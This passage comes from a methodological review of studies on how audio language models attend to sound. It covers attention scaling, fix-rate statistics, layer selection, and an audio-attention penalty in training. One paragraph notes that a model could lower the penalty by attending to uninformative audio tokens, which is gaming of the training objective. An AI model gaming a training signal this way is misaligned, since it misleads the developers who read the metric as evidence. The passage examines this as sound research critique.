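Fix rates are hard to interpret because they include only questions that the model got wrong, where changing the answer can't make the score worse. If a disturbance made the model choose at random among all four options, the model would correct 25 percent of its errors. If the disturbance made it choose at random among the other three options, it would correct 33 percent. A fix rate of 20 percent could therefore arise even if the model used the audio no better than before.

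The table above suggests that part of the effect comes from simply disturbing the attention. Flattening the attention in Audio Flamingo 3 corrected 13.1 percent of errors, even though sharpening it worked better. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, flattening worked better than sharpening, but sharpening still corrected slightly more errors than upweighting did.

When Kulkarni and colleagues applied scaling in all layers, accuracy across all questions fell in five of the six combinations of model and task. The exception was DeSTA2.5-Audio on the earliest-sound task, where accuracy rose from 50.75 to 51.70 percent. For Audio Flamingo 3, overall accuracy fell from about 58 to 49 percent.

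Before scaling, Audio Flamingo 3 had 965 right answers and 692 wrong ones. If the fix rates and these accuracies come from the same setting, scaling corrected about 140 of the wrong answers and made about 295 of the right ones (31 percent) wrong. By the same estimate, scaling in DeSTA2.5-Audio corrected about 20 percent of the wrong answers and made about 21 percent of the right ones wrong.

Random answering would have spoiled more correct answers than the disturbance did. To correct 20 percent of the errors by chance, a disturbance would have to replace about 80 percent of all answers with random choices, which would also spoil about 60 percent of the correct ones. But if a disturbance mainly affected questions on which the model was nearly undecided between two options, it could correct and spoil answers at similar rates, as happened in DeSTA2.5-Audio, without giving the model better access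 to the sound.

Gong and colleagues tested whether random changes would help as much as their method, a control that the audio studies lack. Their method strengthens image tokens whose attention has recently risen and weakens those that have dominated for several steps. It raised the score on questions about relations from 64.39 to 67.21. Altering the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave 64.52, and random changes of the same size gave 64.60, so random disturbance explains very little of the gain in that experiment. A similar control for audio would add random numbers of the same size as the changes from scaling to the audio attention scores.

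### One layer at a time

Kulkarni and colleagues then applied each model's better form of scaling to one layer at a time. Audio Flamingo 3 improved most with sharpening at layer 20, and DeSTA2.5-Audio improved most with flattening at layer 9. Scaling only these layers raised average accuracy across the two models from 55.9 to 59.1 percent. Accuracy reflects the answers that scaling made wrong as well as those it corrected, so it is better evidence than the fix rates.

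However, the paper does not report using separate questions to choose the layers. It plots the change in accuracy for every layer and reports the gain at the peak, and the best of many layers will look good partly by luck. Suppose altering a layer has no real effect on accuracy but switches 100 of the 1,657 answers between right and wrong at random. The number of right answers would typically rise or fall by about 10, and the best of 28 layers would show a gain of about 20, or 1.2 percentage points.

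The reported gain of 3.2 points is about 53 questions per model, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it unless the changes switch many more answers than that. But the paper's two accuracy figures for the unmodified DeSTA2.5-Audio on the longest sound, 54.92 and 57.14 percent, differ by 2.2 points. Testing layers 20 and 9 on new questions would give a fairer estimate of the gain.

### Why one model gains from sharpening and the other from flattening

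Sharpening the attention helps Audio Flamingo 3, while flattening it helps DeSTA2.5-Audio. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the first model may attend to the right parts of the recording too imprecisely, and the second may attend to the wrong parts. But they infer this from which change helped each model, so the opposite results would have led them to the opposite diagnoses. Since their recordings come with event times, they could check directly whether Audio Flamingo 3's attention falls on the correct sound.

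That check would not work for DeSTA2.5-Audio, because an attention map over its 64 audio tokens has no time axis. For the same reason, flattening attention across those tokens does not spread it evenly over the recording. This difference in design could explain why the two models respond differently.

It is also possible that both models benefited from more attention to audio. In the three-token example, doubling positive scores raised the audio share more than upweighting did (.53 compared with .43). With negative scores, multiplying by .2 also raised it more (.60 compared with .49). If Audio Flamingo 3's audio scores are mostly positive and DeSTA2.5-Audio's mostly negative, the intervention that worked better in each model may have been the one that raised the audio share more. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report the share after each change, so their comparison can't rule this out.

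The fault may also lie at positions whose attention they left unchanged. In *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, Primus and Widmer (2026) found that in three open models, information about when a sound occurs gathers in the middle layers at the tokens that name the sound. Shifting the vectors at these tokens systematically changed the models' judgements about the order of sounds, but did not reliably change the start times they gave. In a multiple-choice question, the names of the sounds are in the options. If a model fails to store the right time at the tokens for "dog barking", changing how the last prompt token attends to the audio might improve the answer without fixing the cause.

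### Training a model to attend to audio

When Jeong and colleagues trained models to give timestamps, the audio share rose as a by-product. Their reward did not depend on attention, so the rise was at least weak evidence that the models used the audio differently. Developers can also reward attention itself during training, but a higher share then mainly shows that the training worked as designed and is little evidence of how the models use the audio.

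Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Escape the Language Prior*, trained Qwen3-Omni-30B in this way. For selected words $t$ in the model's reasoning, they penalise low attention to audio:

$$\text{penalty}_t = -\log(a_t + \varepsilon), \qquad a_t = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \max_h s_{\ell h}(t)$$

Here $s_{\ell h}(t)$ is a head's audio share, $L$ is a set of deep layers, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The penalty uses only the largest audio share in each layer and does not account for the value vectors. A model could therefore lower the penalty by directing one head's attention in each layer to an audio token that contributes almost nothing to the head's output.

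The audio share responded strongly to the penalty, while accuracy on the training questions fell:

| Weight of the penalty | Audio share after training | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .025 | 79.0% |
| .05 | .132 | 77.8% |
| .1 | .360 | 76.8% |
| .5 | .329 | 74.2% |

The share rose fourteenfold, while performance on the training questions got slightly worse. Xiao and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps the model from learning shortcuts that work only on these questions. In support, they report that adding it raised average accuracy on four other benchmarks from 70.46 to 71.39 percent. The penalty may well be useful, but a better score doesn't show that the additional attention carried information from the recording.

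Two of their other experiments test audio use more directly. The first compared removing the most attended parts of the recording with removing random parts of equal length. When 10 percent was removed, accuracy fell 4.2 points more for the most attended parts than for random ones in the model trained without the penalty, and 4.6 points more in the model trained with it. At 30 percent, the differences were 4.6 and 4.2 points, and at 50 percent they were 4.6 and 6.8. The most attended parts mattered more than random ones in both models, but training the model to attend to audio did not consistently increase the difference. This fits the argument that the share of attention on audio is weaker evidence once training rewards it, although the test concerns where the attention falls more than how much there is.

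The second experiment replaced recordings with silence. On 200 random MMAU questions, the model with the new training lost 26 points of accuracy, and a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning lost 24. On 200 questions that the original model had got wrong without audio, the first lost 50 points and the second lost 39. The new training therefore seems to have increased audio use, at least on questions that require listening.

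This increase can't be credited to the attention penalty, because the method also gives more weight in training to words for which the recording strongly changes the model's uncertainty. That weighting could increase audio use on its own. Xiao and colleagues trained a version with only the weighting, so repeating the silence test on it would show what the penalty adds.
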